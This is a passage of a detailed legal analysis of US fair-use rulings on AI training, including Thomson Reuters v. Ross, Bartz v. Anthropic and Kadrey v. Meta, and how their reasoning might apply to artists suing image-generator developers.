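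Mills concludes that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That overstates the decision, since the judges also found that Ross's use was barely transformative and that its product was a substitute for Westlaw. Mills also wrongly reports that the Third Circuit affirmed *Bartz*, a California case over which that court has no authority.

In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, written for the New York litigation against OpenAI, Sag (2026) argues that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. If he is right, the Third Circuit's remarks about licensing help artists only when the first fair-use factor weighs against the developer.

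The judges said that if good faith still matters to fair use, Ross's conduct counted against it. According to Brinsa, Ross had tried to enter Westlaw with the credentials of a law firm that had invested in Ross, after hearing that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee asked about an account while posing as a solo lawyer, and another used a student account without disclosing that he worked for a competitor.

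### Why UpCodes could publish whole standards

Ross had relied heavily on the Third Circuit's April 2026 decision about UpCodes, the website that republished technical standards from building codes for free. UpCodes used only the versions that governments had adopted, usually not the latest ones, and organized them by jurisdiction with any local amendments, as Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* describes. ASTM, which writes the standards, asked for a preliminary injunction ordering UpCodes to remove them while the suit continued. The trial judge refused because UpCodes was likely to succeed on fair use, and the Third Circuit affirmed.

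UpCodes was probably within its rights to show the public entire copyrighted standards, while Ross lost even though it showed nobody a headnote. The results are easier to reconcile by looking at purpose and market harm than at how much the public saw. UpCodes copied the standards to tell people what the law required, and ASTM had failed to prove that the site was taking over its market, according to Sterne Kessler. Ross also gave people the law, but it could have done so without the headnotes, which were a private editor's account of the law. Ross was also openly trying to win Westlaw's customers.

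Hiding the training copies from customers may therefore not be enough for an image developer in the Third Circuit. *UpCodes* otherwise offers developers little, because paintings don't become law and a developer couldn't justify copying them by the public's need to read them. The case suggests that an artist seeking a preliminary injunction against a developer should bring good evidence of lost business.

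### Criticism and a request for rehearing

Dave Hansen's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026), published three days after the ruling, accused the court of getting "merger" wrong and doing fair use a disservice. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because owning the words would amount to owning the idea. For example, there is a limited number of accurate ways to say that accepting rent waives a notice to quit. But Bibas counted only headnotes whose wording differed substantially from the opinions, which suggests that the editors did have some choice.

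The Copyright Alliance, which had filed a brief for Thomson Reuters in the appeal (Copyright Alliance, 2025), took the opposite view. Nine days after the decision, it published *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Its October 2026 brief in the OpenAI litigation argues that AI training does not serve a transformative purpose, and that a transformative purpose would not decide the case anyway. This goes further than the Third Circuit, which judged Ross's use of Thomson Reuters's headnotes and made no ruling about AI training in general.

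In early November, Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The full court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December 2026. If it refuses, Ross will have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. If it agrees, the September opinion will normally lose its force while the full court reconsiders.

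The merger dispute matters to artists even though merger is rarely a problem for paintings. If a later court decides that the headnotes were never protected, it will not need to decide whether copying them was fair. Artists would then lose their only appellate precedent on AI training for a reason unrelated to pictures.

### Moving the reasoning from headnotes to pictures

The main differences between Ross's search engine and an image generator do not all favor the same side:

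| | Ross | Image generator | Side it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works copied | Short, largely factual notes | Mostly creative pictures | Artists |
| Their role in training | Questions | Examples of what to produce | Artists |
| Output | Passages from public opinions | New pictures | Disputed |
| Uses of the product | Legal research | Many | Developers |
| Free material to use instead | Ten million opinions | Old or freely licensed pictures | Developers, if there are too few |

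#### Creativity and the role of the copied works

Artworks are much closer to the core of what copyright protects than headnotes are. The second factor, the nature of the copied work, slightly favored Ross but will probably count against developers of image generators. The effect should be modest, because the Ninth Circuit gives the factor little weight when an artist has already put the pictures online. Artists may benefit more from how much easier it is to prove originality and copying. Thomson Reuters spent years arguing over whether its headnotes were original and which of them Ross had copied. Few developers will deny that a painting is original, and an artist whose picture was in the training collection can prove copying without an expert comparing versions of a sentence.

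The copied works also play a different role in training. In Ross's memos, the questions came from headnotes and the answers from public judicial opinions, and the product returned public text. In an image generator, the caption is more like the question and the picture is more like the answer. Artists can therefore argue that their work shapes what customers receive much more directly than the headnotes did. If Ross needed a better justification for copying headnotes, a developer arguably needs one at least as good for copying artworks.

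Developers can reply that Ross took something unusually close to Westlaw's own product. The memos often repeated an editor's match between a point of law and a passage, and customers pay Westlaw to find such matches. An illustrator's customers pay for particular pictures, which a general model does not normally supply.

#### New pictures as output

The Third Circuit noted that Ross's AI was not generative, meaning it created no new expression. The judges did not say whether generating new expression would have helped or hurt Ross.

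Ross's customers got only existing text, whereas an image generator's customers may get a picture that no one has made before. This difference could help a developer because copyright exists partly to encourage new works, and *Campbell* favors uses that add something new. But illustrators also sell new pictures, and a court that asks about ultimate purpose, as the Third Circuit did, could find that artists and developers both supply pictures to people who need them.

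Sag argues in his OpenAI brief that courts should measure transformativeness by a model's outputs under realistic conditions. Under his theory of non-expressive use, Ross should have won. The Third Circuit also claims to look at output, but it examined what the product was for. A generator that never reproduced a training picture would pass Sag's test but could still fail the Third Circuit's.

#### Competition

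Ross had one product and one obvious rival, which its executives hoped to replace. The evidence against most image developers is less clear. A court would have to decide how much the many uses of a general image generator overlap with what illustrators sell, a question the Third Circuit could avoid.

A generator tuned to one illustrator's style and sold to her publishers for less than she charges is much closer to Ross, so the ruling strengthens her case on the first fair-use factor. The ruling should pose little risk to a company that trains a filter to detect violent pictures.

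#### Whether developers have an alternative

The Third Circuit's remark about ease could hurt developers that scraped pictures because scraping was the quickest way to get them. Artists will argue that these developers, like Ross, had lawful material available but preferred not to do the extra work of using it.

The comparison is weaker if lawful material is too scarce. Ross needed questions for 25,000 memos and had ten million opinions to draw them from. An image developer needs far more material, and a model can't learn from old paintings what a modern kitchen or an electric car looks like. Sag argues that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. But a developer would have to prove that it needed so many pictures, and an artist could undermine that claim by pointing to a good generator trained only on licensed ones. Even if the developer did prove it, a court might treat a shortage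 of affordable licenses as a business problem rather than the kind of necessity found in the software cases.

#### The obstacle in California

A California judge who found the Third Circuit persuasive would still have to follow *Connectix*, which excused copying for a product that competed directly with Sony's console. Developers can argue from it that a shared purpose and direct competition are not enough to defeat fair use in California. Artists can answer that Connectix had to copy Sony's software to learn how it worked, and that the Third Circuit distinguished copying that is necessary from copying that is merely easier.

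## Bartz v. Anthropic: fair training and pirated sources

Ross lost over a search engine that returned existing text. Fifteen months before the Third Circuit's decision, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled on a generative model, Anthropic's chatbot Claude. His *Order on Fair Use* (2025) addressed three issues separately. Anthropic won on fair use for training language models and for scanning books it had bought, but lost on keeping books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

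### How Anthropic got its books

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. By then the company had downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books, some of them duplicates. In early 2021 one of its founders downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 books he knew to be pirated. Anthropic then took at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror.

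In 2024 Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He asked major publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Files from both sources went into a central library that Anthropic planned to keep forever. Engineers chose sets of books from it, copied them, removed clutter such as page numbers, and converted the text to numbers for training. The authors said the finished models also contained compressed copies of their books. Alsup assumed this was true because Anthropic was asking for summary judgment, which required him to resolve doubts in the authors' favor.

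He weighed the four factors separately for each use:

| Factor | Training | Scanning purchased books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the works | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |

### The three rulings

Alsup called the training transformative, "spectacularly so". Anthropic's program had mapped statistical relationships between fragments of text so that a model could write new text, and he thought this had almost nothing to do with the ordinary use of a book. He did not follow the trial ruling against Ross because Ross's AI was not generative. The Third Circuit has since upheld that ruling.

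The plaintiffs' better argument was that Anthropic did not need their books. Alsup accepted that it could have trained on other books, or on none, such as by paying writers to produce examples. But a language model needs billions of words. Since Anthropic reasonably needed a huge number of works, he thought using any one of them was about as reasonable as using any other. *Warhol* had left open whether to judge necessity for each work or for the whole collection, and Alsup's answer favors developers. The company that added an illustrator's 600 pictures to a collection of two billion could make the same argument.

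Alsup assumed that a market for training licenses could develop, but he held that copyright does not entitle authors to that market. The Third Circuit later counted a developing license market against Ross, but it considered Ross's use barely transformative. Alsup also refused to count competition from new works written with Claude as market harm. Judge Chhabria disagreed on this point in *Kadrey*.

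Anthropic argued that scanning its paper books was fair use because it was a step towards training. Alsup found it fair on the narrower ground that each digital file replaced one paper book, which Anthropic owned and then destroyed. The replacement saved space and made the text searchable, and Anthropic did not share the files outside the company.

If Alsup is right, an image developer could do the same with second-hand exhibition catalogs and photography books, and train on the scans without asking the artists, who would earn nothing from the used sales. His reasoning doesn't extend to pictures downloaded from the web, because the original stays on the website and the developer ends up with an additional copy.

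Anthropic argued that its library of pirated books, too, was only a step towards training. Alsup thought that storing books for whatever use might come up was a separate use and not transformative. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them again, and each copy replaced one it could have bought. Alsup based his view on what Anthropic had done with the copies, not on bad faith, which the company accepted for the purposes of its motion.

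Judge Alsup also doubted that anyone could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when they could have bought it, even if they trained on it immediately and then deleted it. But he said he did not need to decide the case on that basis, so that doubt is not part of his holding. The holding concerns a company that kept all the pirated books it downloaded.

Alsup only denied Anthropic summary judgment on the pirated library. The plaintiffs had not asked for summary judgment, so he planned a trial on the pirated copies and the damages.

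Other authorities treat a pirated source less severely. Two days later, Chhabria ruled on Meta's downloads from pirate libraries in light of the training they were for. The Copyright Office had taken a middle position in its report on AI training, concluding that knowingly using pirated works should weigh against a developer but not decide the matter. The Ninth Circuit has not chosen between these approaches.

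### The comparison with a person who reads

The authors argued that training a model on their books was like using the books to teach a person to write, and that they should be able to prevent it. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that readers may have to pay to get a book, but that making them pay again each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing "would be unthinkable". In his view, someone could memorize the modern classics for their style, then write in a blend of those styles, without infringing anything.

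One objection to comparing training with reading is that reading doesn't make a copy. The Copyright Act defines copies as material objects, so even a perfectly memorized novel is not a copy. Training requires several copies, and Alsup assumed that the finished models contained more. The comparison may show that learning is a harmless purpose, but the copying still has to qualify as fair use. A person can look at a photograph on Getty's website without needing a defense, but a company that saves millions of Getty's photographs to its own storage needs one.

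The Copyright Office had already rejected the comparison between machine learning and human learning. It pointed out that a student can't copy every book in the library to educate herself. It also thought the two differed in ways that matter to copyright, because people retain imperfect impressions of a work, shaped by their own personality and experience, while a developer trains on perfect copies and gets a model that can create at superhuman speed and scale.

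The point about the student barely weakens Alsup's ruling, since he also expected Anthropic to get its books lawfully. Scale is a more serious problem. An art school graduate who has studied an illustrator's covers can compete with her for a few commissions a month, but a generator can fill orders from thousands of publishers at once. Alsup's only stated reason for treating the two alike was his view that copyright does not protect authors from competition.

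The comparison also fits image generators less well than Claude. Alsup described a writer who blends many influences, and he noted that Claude had not reproduced any author's identifiable style. People often ask image generators for the style of a particular artist. A human artist may imitate that style too, so a developer can still use the comparison, but it can't rely on its model not reproducing an individual artist's style.

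Even without the comparison, Alsup could have reached the same result by finding the training transformative simply because predicting text is so different from reading a novel.

### The premise that no infringing text reached users

Alsup said repeatedly that the authors did not claim Claude had given anyone an infringing copy of their books. Anthropic had placed software between the model and the user to filter requests and answers, and Alsup compared this to Google's limits on snippets. He assumed the models had memorized the authors' works and could have reproduced them almost word for word. He still considered the training fair, because those copies did not reach users.

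He wrote that "Authors would have a different case" if infringing text had reached users, and that they could still bring one if it ever did. He didn't say who would win it. On a narrow reading, authors could sue over the infringing answers but the training would remain fair, while on a broader reading the training itself might lose its fair-use defense. The broader reading has some support because he relied on the absence of infringing output under three of the four factors. For instance, he found the amount of copying especially reasonable because nothing traceable to the authors' books reached the public.

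A judge therefore can't simply adopt Alsup's conclusion if there is evidence that an image generator produces recognizable film characters or near copies of photographs. Developers that publish their model's weights face a further difficulty, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the filter.

### A $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic settled before the trial. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, and the class that Alsup had certified eventually covered 482,460 works, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before lawyers' fees and costs, which is four times the usual minimum of $750.

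Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Owners had by then claimed 91.3% of the works, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) repeats a calculation that about $3,127 will remain for each claimed work after fees and costs, typically shared with the publisher. In August, two law firms appealed over fees, and a class member appealed over objections that included the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. Despite the appeals, payments began in the week of November 23 with a first installment of $2,203.56 per work (Faisal, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, 2026).

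The settlement is a poor guide to the price of a training license. Alsup had already held that the training was fair use, so only the pirated library remained for trial. Anthropic also stated that it had not used any part of the Library Genesis or Pirate Library Mirror collections to train its commercially released models. Owners gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying of their books, but kept any claims over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025. Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files.

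The settlement sets no precedent because it is an agreement between the parties. To approve it, Martínez-Olguín had to decide whether its terms were fair, reasonable and adequate for the class, not whether Anthropic had infringed. The settlement also ended the case before the Ninth Circuit could review Alsup's view of fair use, so his order remains one trial judge's opinion. According to Writer Beware, about 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own suits, so a court may still rule on Anthropic's downloads.

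Artists are unlikely to receive a similar sum even if a court finds that a developer used pirated pictures. The class included only books whose owners had registered them with the Copyright Office within certain time limits, which made them eligible for statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. An illustrator who never registers her drawings can usually recover only her actual losses and the developer's profits from the infringement, and both are hard to prove when each drawing is one of billions of training images.

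### Applying the split to scraped pictures

A judge who followed Alsup's reasoning in an image case would ask whether the training was fair and whether the developer was entitled to the copy it started from. Alsup distinguished purchased copies from those taken from pirate libraries, but a picture downloaded from a public web page is neither. Whether the developer was entitled to that copy probably depends on how the picture got online and what restrictions, if any, the developer had to bypass to download it.

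#### Openly posted pictures

An artist who posts a drawing on a public website must expect visitors' browsers to copy it, since a browser has to download a picture to show it. It is much less clear that she also agrees to let companies store the drawing and train on it, so developers need fair use to cover these copies as well.

Alsup objected to the pirated library mainly because Anthropic had taken for free what it could have bought. That objection is weak when an artist lets everyone see the picture for free, but stronger when she shows a small version and sells the full-size file, and the developer gets that file without paying.

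What the developer does with the downloads afterward could matter more. Alsup contrasted Anthropic with the search engine in *Kelly*, which deleted each full-size photograph as soon as it had made a thumbnail. A developer that deletes its pictures after training can claim to be doing much the same, but one that keeps them permanently for its engineers to use as they like looks more like Anthropic, even if every picture came from a public page.

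No US court appears to have decided whether a picture that anyone may view counts as lawfully acquired for training.

#### Paywalls and technical barriers

A developer that gets around a paywall to take pictures is in nearly the same position as Anthropic, because it could have paid. It may also violate section 1201(a) of the Copyright Act, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act added in 1998. That section forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a plaintiff does not have to connect the circumvention to any infringement, although it left open how the rule relates to fair use. In California, a developer could therefore win on fair use for training and still be liable for how it got the pictures.

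Many barriers let people see a work but try to stop them from saving it, and it is disputed whether these control access. YouTube, the main example, lets anyone watch its videos but uses a measure called a "rolling cipher" to prevent downloads. In April 2026 a New York judge, Alvin Hellerstein, let Sony Music pursue a claim that the AI music company Udio had circumvented YouTube's measures to collect training data. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that Udio had argued that those measures control copying rather than access. In January, a magistrate judge in the Northern District of California had let a similar claim over YouTube clips go ahead, according to Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026).

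Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* quotes a 2017 California decision that took the opposite view, reading section 1201(a) as excluding technologies that permit access and only restrict copying. Nvidia makes a related argument against a group of YouTubers. According to Kim's *Nvidia Says YouTubers' AI Scraping Suit Undermines Fair Use* (2026), the company says Congress left people free to get around barriers to copying so that they could make fair use of works.

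Barriers that tell people and machines apart may give artists a better claim. Google uses SearchGuard, a system that includes CAPTCHA tests, to keep automated programs out of its search results. Reddit sued the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity for bypassing it to collect Reddit posts. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the court found SearchGuard could control access even though human visitors see the same posts freely. The judge compared it to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. The court also held that Reddit could sue without owning the copyright in the posts, because the statute protects anyone injured by the circumvention. A website that hosts artists' portfolios could use both points against a scraper.

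None of these rulings found a company liable. They all came before trial, at a stage when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Whitford (2026) noted in *Sustained YouTube scraping claim in US a boost for creators; questions remain* that an appellate decision on such claims was still pending in April 2026. The rulings concern music, video and text, but their logic suggests that a login page or a CAPTCHA on an artist's site would count as an access control. A visible watermark probably would not, since it doesn't stop anyone from opening the picture.

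#### Terms that forbid scraping

Many websites only ask crawlers to stay away, usually through a robots.txt file that lists the parts of the site automated programs should not visit. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI for ignoring such files, and Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed the claim under section 1201. He called the instructions "merely requests" because a crawler can ignore them without getting past any barrier, in a passage quoted in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* on Eric Goldman's blog. In an *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025), he also refused to let Ziff Davis add allegations about industry practice because they would not have saved the claim.

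A website's terms of use can go further if they form a contract. The Ninth Circuit held in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014) that a link to the terms at the bottom of each page is not enough to bind a visitor who has no other notice of them. The operator of a crawler that never logs in or clicks "I agree" may therefore not have accepted the terms. The contract is also usually between the visitor and the website, so an artist who posts her work on a large platform often can't enforce the platform's terms herself.

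A contract claim also has to survive preemption, the rule that state law can't duplicate or obstruct federal copyright law. In 2024 Alsup dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that scraped public posts, partly because X was trying to use its terms to control copying that copyright law left to others. A court dismissed Reddit's unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims as preempted, and Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* failed for the same reason (Sookman, 2025). Courts have been more willing to enforce promises that go beyond copying, though they differ on which claims are preempted.

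A "no AI training" notice probably has little effect on fair use itself, since under *Campbell* being refused permission doesn't weigh against the copier. Alsup said that Anthropic could have bought its books or "otherwise accessed" them lawfully, and an artist could argue that scraping against a site's terms is not lawful access. But he was writing about pirate sites and did not consider terms of use.

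#### Unlicensed reposts

Suppose the illustrator keeps her fantasy covers behind a login, but a fan copies one to a free wallpaper site, where a crawler finds it. The copy is as unauthorized as a book on Library Genesis. Developers who bought the site's collection would get no permission to use her picture, because neither the fan nor the site had any rights in it to sell.

The Ninth Circuit has come close to this situation once, in *Perfect 10*, when it sided with Google over thumbnails of reposted photographs. Alsup wrote that the decision did not help Anthropic because Google had copied the pirated pictures only incidentally, while indexing the whole web, whereas for Anthropic "piracy was the point".

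A developer that trains on a broad crawl of the web can argue that any reposts in it are incidental too. That argument gets weaker the more the developer knows. If its staff pick a site because it is full of scanned comics and art books, they are using it as a pirate library. Most developers probably fall in between, because anyone who scrapes billions of pictures must know that some are unauthorized copies but can't easily tell which.

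Artists can also distinguish *Perfect 10* on its facts. Google had to copy the reposted picture because it was indexing the page where the picture appeared. A developer has no particular interest in that page and could train on a licensed copy of the picture or on a different picture. No court appears to have considered this argument. Most of the litigation over reposted photographs concerns the site that hosts them. In *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc*, as summarized by the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, the Second Circuit sent back to the lower court the question of whether Shutterstock qualified for hosts' legal protection against liability for what users upload. That protection covers storing material for users, so it would not help a developer that collected the pictures itself.

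## Kadrey v. Meta: whether competition from non-infringing output counts as market harm

Two days after Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same California district reached the same result for Meta but disagreed with Alsup about competition. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Chhabria wrote that training a generative model on copyrighted works without permission will probably be illegal in most cases, because the model can flood the market with competing works even if they copy none of the originals. Meta won only because the plaintiffs had offered no adequate evidence of this harm. Chhabria expected high-quality generated images to greatly affect the market for such images, so his reasoning could help artists more than the result hurts them.

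### How Meta won

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Junot Díaz and Andrew Sean Greer, sued Meta over Llama, its family of free-to-download language models. Meta's engineers especially wanted to train on books, which are long, consistent and well written. The company discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses. But publishers generally did not hold the right to license books for AI training, some never replied, and only one proposed a price. Meta gave up on licensing and downloaded books from pirate libraries, including at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

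Chhabria called the training highly transformative. People use Llama to edit emails, translate text or find recipes, whereas they read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education. Meta expected its generative AI to earn between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, but he did not think this commercial purpose was enough to make the first factor weigh against Meta.

Judge Chhabria wrote in a footnote that training could be less transformative if the developer designed the model to make works that compete with its training material, even if those works are not substantially similar to it. He saw no sign that Meta had designed Llama to write books that compete with the plaintiffs'. An image generator fits the footnote's description more closely than Llama does because it makes only pictures, so its developer can't point to recipes and translations as Meta did.

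Chhabria also rejected Meta's reliance on *Sega* and *Connectix*, two reverse-engineering cases, because Llama learned from the choice and order of words, which is how authors express themselves. He distinguished *Google Books* on similar grounds, since Google's index would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish, but a language model needs good writing. A judge could apply the same reasoning to an image generator whose developer selected attractive pictures.

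Judge Chhabria accepted that Meta had to copy whole books, since a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one. But he noted that this argument hurt Meta on the fourth factor, market harm, because a model that learns more from books is also more likely to be able to write competing ones. With the first factor so clearly in Meta's favor, he thought the plaintiffs could prevail only by winning decisively on the fourth.

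### How much text Llama would repeat

An author loses sales if people can read her book through the model. Meta had further trained its models not to reproduce text. When Meta's expert used prompts designed to make a model repeat its training material, no Llama model produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got the model most prone to repetition to produce 50 words and punctuation marks in 60% of her tests, but she conceded that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. Chhabria considered this tiny compared with the scattered snippets, totaling almost 16% of a book, that the Second Circuit had allowed in *Google*.

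### Why lost license fees did not count

The plaintiffs' market argument was mostly about license fees. They said Meta had harmed the market for licensing books as training data by copying books without paying. The two sides disputed at length whether such a market existed or was likely to develop, but Chhabria held that the question was irrelevant because the argument was circular.

Chhabria relied on a 2020 Ninth Circuit decision, *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School*, for the rule that lost licensing fees for a transformative use are not a harm. If they were, the fourth factor would favor the owner in every case, since every unpaid use is also an unsold license. For example, a poet quoted in a review without payment could always count the critic's unpaid fee as a loss, even though the purpose of a fair use case is to decide whether the critic owed a fee at all. The judges in the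 California image suits also have to follow *Tresóna*.

Alsup had taken the same view of training licenses. That view is compatible with the Third Circuit's later finding on licenses in *Ross* if lost licensing fees count only when a use is barely transformative, as Ross's was.

Chhabria expected developers that lose on fair use to pay for training material rather than stop building models, and he called the opposite prediction "ridiculous". But he reasoned that a company needs a license if its copying threatens some other harm to the market, so the missing license fee can't itself be that harm.

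### The argument for market dilution

The plaintiffs barely mentioned market dilution, which Judge Chhabria considered the potentially winning argument. Market dilution happens when a model fills the market for a work with competing works that don't copy it, reducing demand for the original. In his example, readers will probably keep buying Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* however many biographies a model can generate, but lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson will lose sales, and fewer people will bother to write biographies.

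The Supreme Court held in *Campbell* that the fourth factor covers only harm from market substitution. Meta argued that output can substitute for a book only if it copies the book's protected expression. Chhabria disagreed. He reasoned that if a reader buys a generated romance novel instead of one by a human author, the generated novel has replaced the other, even if the two share no text. He called this "indirect" substitution, a term he took from an article by Matthew Sag, who had argued that such harm should not count.

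Chhabria admitted that dilution had never made a difference in an earlier case. He thought this was because courts usually compare one new work with one old one, and a single competing novel takes few sales from another. A language model can generate millions of works in a tiny fraction of the time people would need, while Google's and Amazon's search tools could at most give access to existing works.

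Meta also cited *Sega* and *Connectix* to argue that copyright does not protect owners from legitimate competition. Chhabria replied that the products in those cases had not benefited from the creative expression in the copied software. Llama is better at writing because Meta trained it on expressive books, so he did not consider its competition legitimate in the same sense.

This reply weakens one of image developers' better arguments, but the Ninth Circuit has not decided whether Chhabria read its software cases correctly.

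Chhabria did not expect dilution to affect all works equally. He thought readers would keep buying Agatha Christie, but that AI-generated novels might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He thought news articles and gardening guides were more vulnerable than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. He also thought training for a non-profit purpose such as medical research might be fair despite some dilution. But for commercial models, he thought dilution would "often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor", and therefore the case.

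Chhabria didn't need any of this to rule for Meta, so it is dicta, which later courts need not follow. The law professor Edward Lee made this point in Senate testimony a few weeks later (Lee, 2025). He disagreed with Chhabria on dilution and with Alsup on pirated books, and thought both judges had decided more than they needed to.

### The evidence the authors lacked

Meta had the burden of proving fair use. Its expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books, at least shortly afterward. The plaintiffs had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or their own motion. In reply to Meta, they referred briefly to an expert report that cited articles about AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Chhabria held that a defendant wins the fourth factor if it offers evidence of no harm and the copyright owner answers only with speculation.

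He listed four questions that the authors had left open. An illustrator suing the developer of an image generator would need answers to the same ones:

| Chhabria's question | What the authors offered | What an illustrator could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Can this model make competing works? | Nothing specific to Llama | Publishable covers from the defendant's own model |
| Do those works compete with the plaintiff's? | No analysis of the markets for their books | Publishers in her genre that use generated covers |
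| How many sales does she lose? | No figures | Her commissions and license fees over several years |
| Would she lose fewer if developers could not copy? | Nothing | Tests against a model trained without such pictures |

The plaintiffs argued that Judge Chhabria could infer market harm without evidence of it, as the Second Circuit had when the Internet Archive lent out free scans of books. He answered that free identical copies obviously compete with the originals, while dilution requires several inferences. He would have had to assume that people will use Llama in particular to write books, that readers will buy those books instead of the plaintiffs' books, and that Llama writes them meaningfully better because of its copyrighted training material.

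The questions in the first two rows of the table are probably easier for an illustrator to answer than they were for the authors who sued Meta. In 2025, it was unclear whether Llama could write a whole book that anyone would buy. An image generator's ordinary output is a finished picture, and the developer often advertises it as one. The question in the fourth row is the hardest for an illustrator.

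The ruling covered only these thirteen plaintiffs because the suit was not a class action. Chhabria wrote that the ruling did not make Meta's training lawful, and that the plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments". He also said that any evidence from which a jury could find dilution would have prevented summary judgment on the fourth factor. An artist therefore doesn't need conclusive proof of dilution to get to trial if her judge agrees with Chhabria.

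### Schoolchildren and mass production

In *Bartz*, Alsup compared the authors' complaint about competition to a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well" produces an explosion of competing works. He thought copyright law did not protect against that kind of displacement. Chhabria called the comparison inapt. He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works, and he accused Alsup of brushing aside the most important fair-use factor.

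Chhabria is right that training a model and teaching pupils differ enormously in scale, but that does not fully answer Alsup. If competition from lawful new works is not a legal harm, more of it is not one either. Chhabria's better answer is that Llama's ability to compete results partly from copying that infringes unless it is fair use. A school that teaches from books it has bought makes no copies, so a court has no reason to consider what its pupils later publish. Meta did copy the books, so the statute requires the judge to consider the effect of that use on their market.

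### The Copyright Office's support

The U.S. Copyright Office endorsed dilution as a form of market harm in May 2025, before either judge ruled. According to the National Law Review's summary of its report, the Office starts from the wording of the fourth factor, which refers to any "effect" on the potential market. It sees a serious risk that AI systems will produce so much so quickly that they dilute the markets for the kinds of works in their training data. It also thinks a model can harm a creator's market by imitating her style, even when the output isn't substantially similar to any particular work. The Office admitted that this was uncharted territory.

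The Copyright Office's report has less authority than it might have had. The Office released it on May 9, 2025, as a "pre-publication" version. The Trump administration dismissed the Librarian of Congress and the head of the Copyright Office at around the same time, and the Office had still not released a final version that July, according to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025).

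### The Justice Department's opposition

On September 1, 2026, the federal government took the opposite side in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI. The government is not a party, but a statute lets it explain its interest in any pending federal suit. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training language models on written works is fair use and calls Chhabria's treatment of the fourth factor "deeply flawed". It notes that he adopted the dilution theory without briefing and argues that the Copyright Office's report deserves no deference.

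They object mainly that Chhabria merged two uses into one. *Warhol* requires a separate analysis of each use, and the government's lawyers treated training as one use and generating text as another. Training shows the public nothing, so in their view it can't replace any book or article. If a user later generates an infringing text, a court can deal with that text separately.

One weakness of this argument is that the lawyers exclude the model's output when they discuss harm but rely on it when they discuss benefits that training alone can't provide, such as helping someone write a story or compose a song. If a judge may count what the public gains from the output, it is hard to see why she should ignore what authors lose from it.

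Their argument about similarity is stronger. Copyright protects an author's expression, so they maintain that only a work that substantially resembles that expression can count as a substitute for it. A genre is an unprotected idea, and they quote an appeals court's remark that no poet can own the form of a sonnet or a limerick. Chhabria would let a novelist count as market harm the sales she lost to any romance novel from a model trained on her novels, although she could not complain if a human rival wrote the same book. He had reasons for treating the two cases differently, but no earlier decision had done so. The law review article *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* similarly criticizes the Copyright Office for finding harm merely because new works are in the same genre.

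The government's lawyers argued that Chhabria's reasoning would have made Joan Didion liable to Ernest Hemingway each time she published something, because as a teenager she typed out his stories to learn how the sentences worked. That overstates his position. Chhabria thought that one person producing one competing work at a time would rarely do enough harm to matter, and his theory concerns a product that lets anyone produce them by the million. Still, he needs a way to decide how much competition is too much, and he did not supply one.

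The lawyers also argued on policy grounds that a ruling against OpenAI would reduce competition among AI developers, because only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licenses. And they thought a change this large should be left to Congress.

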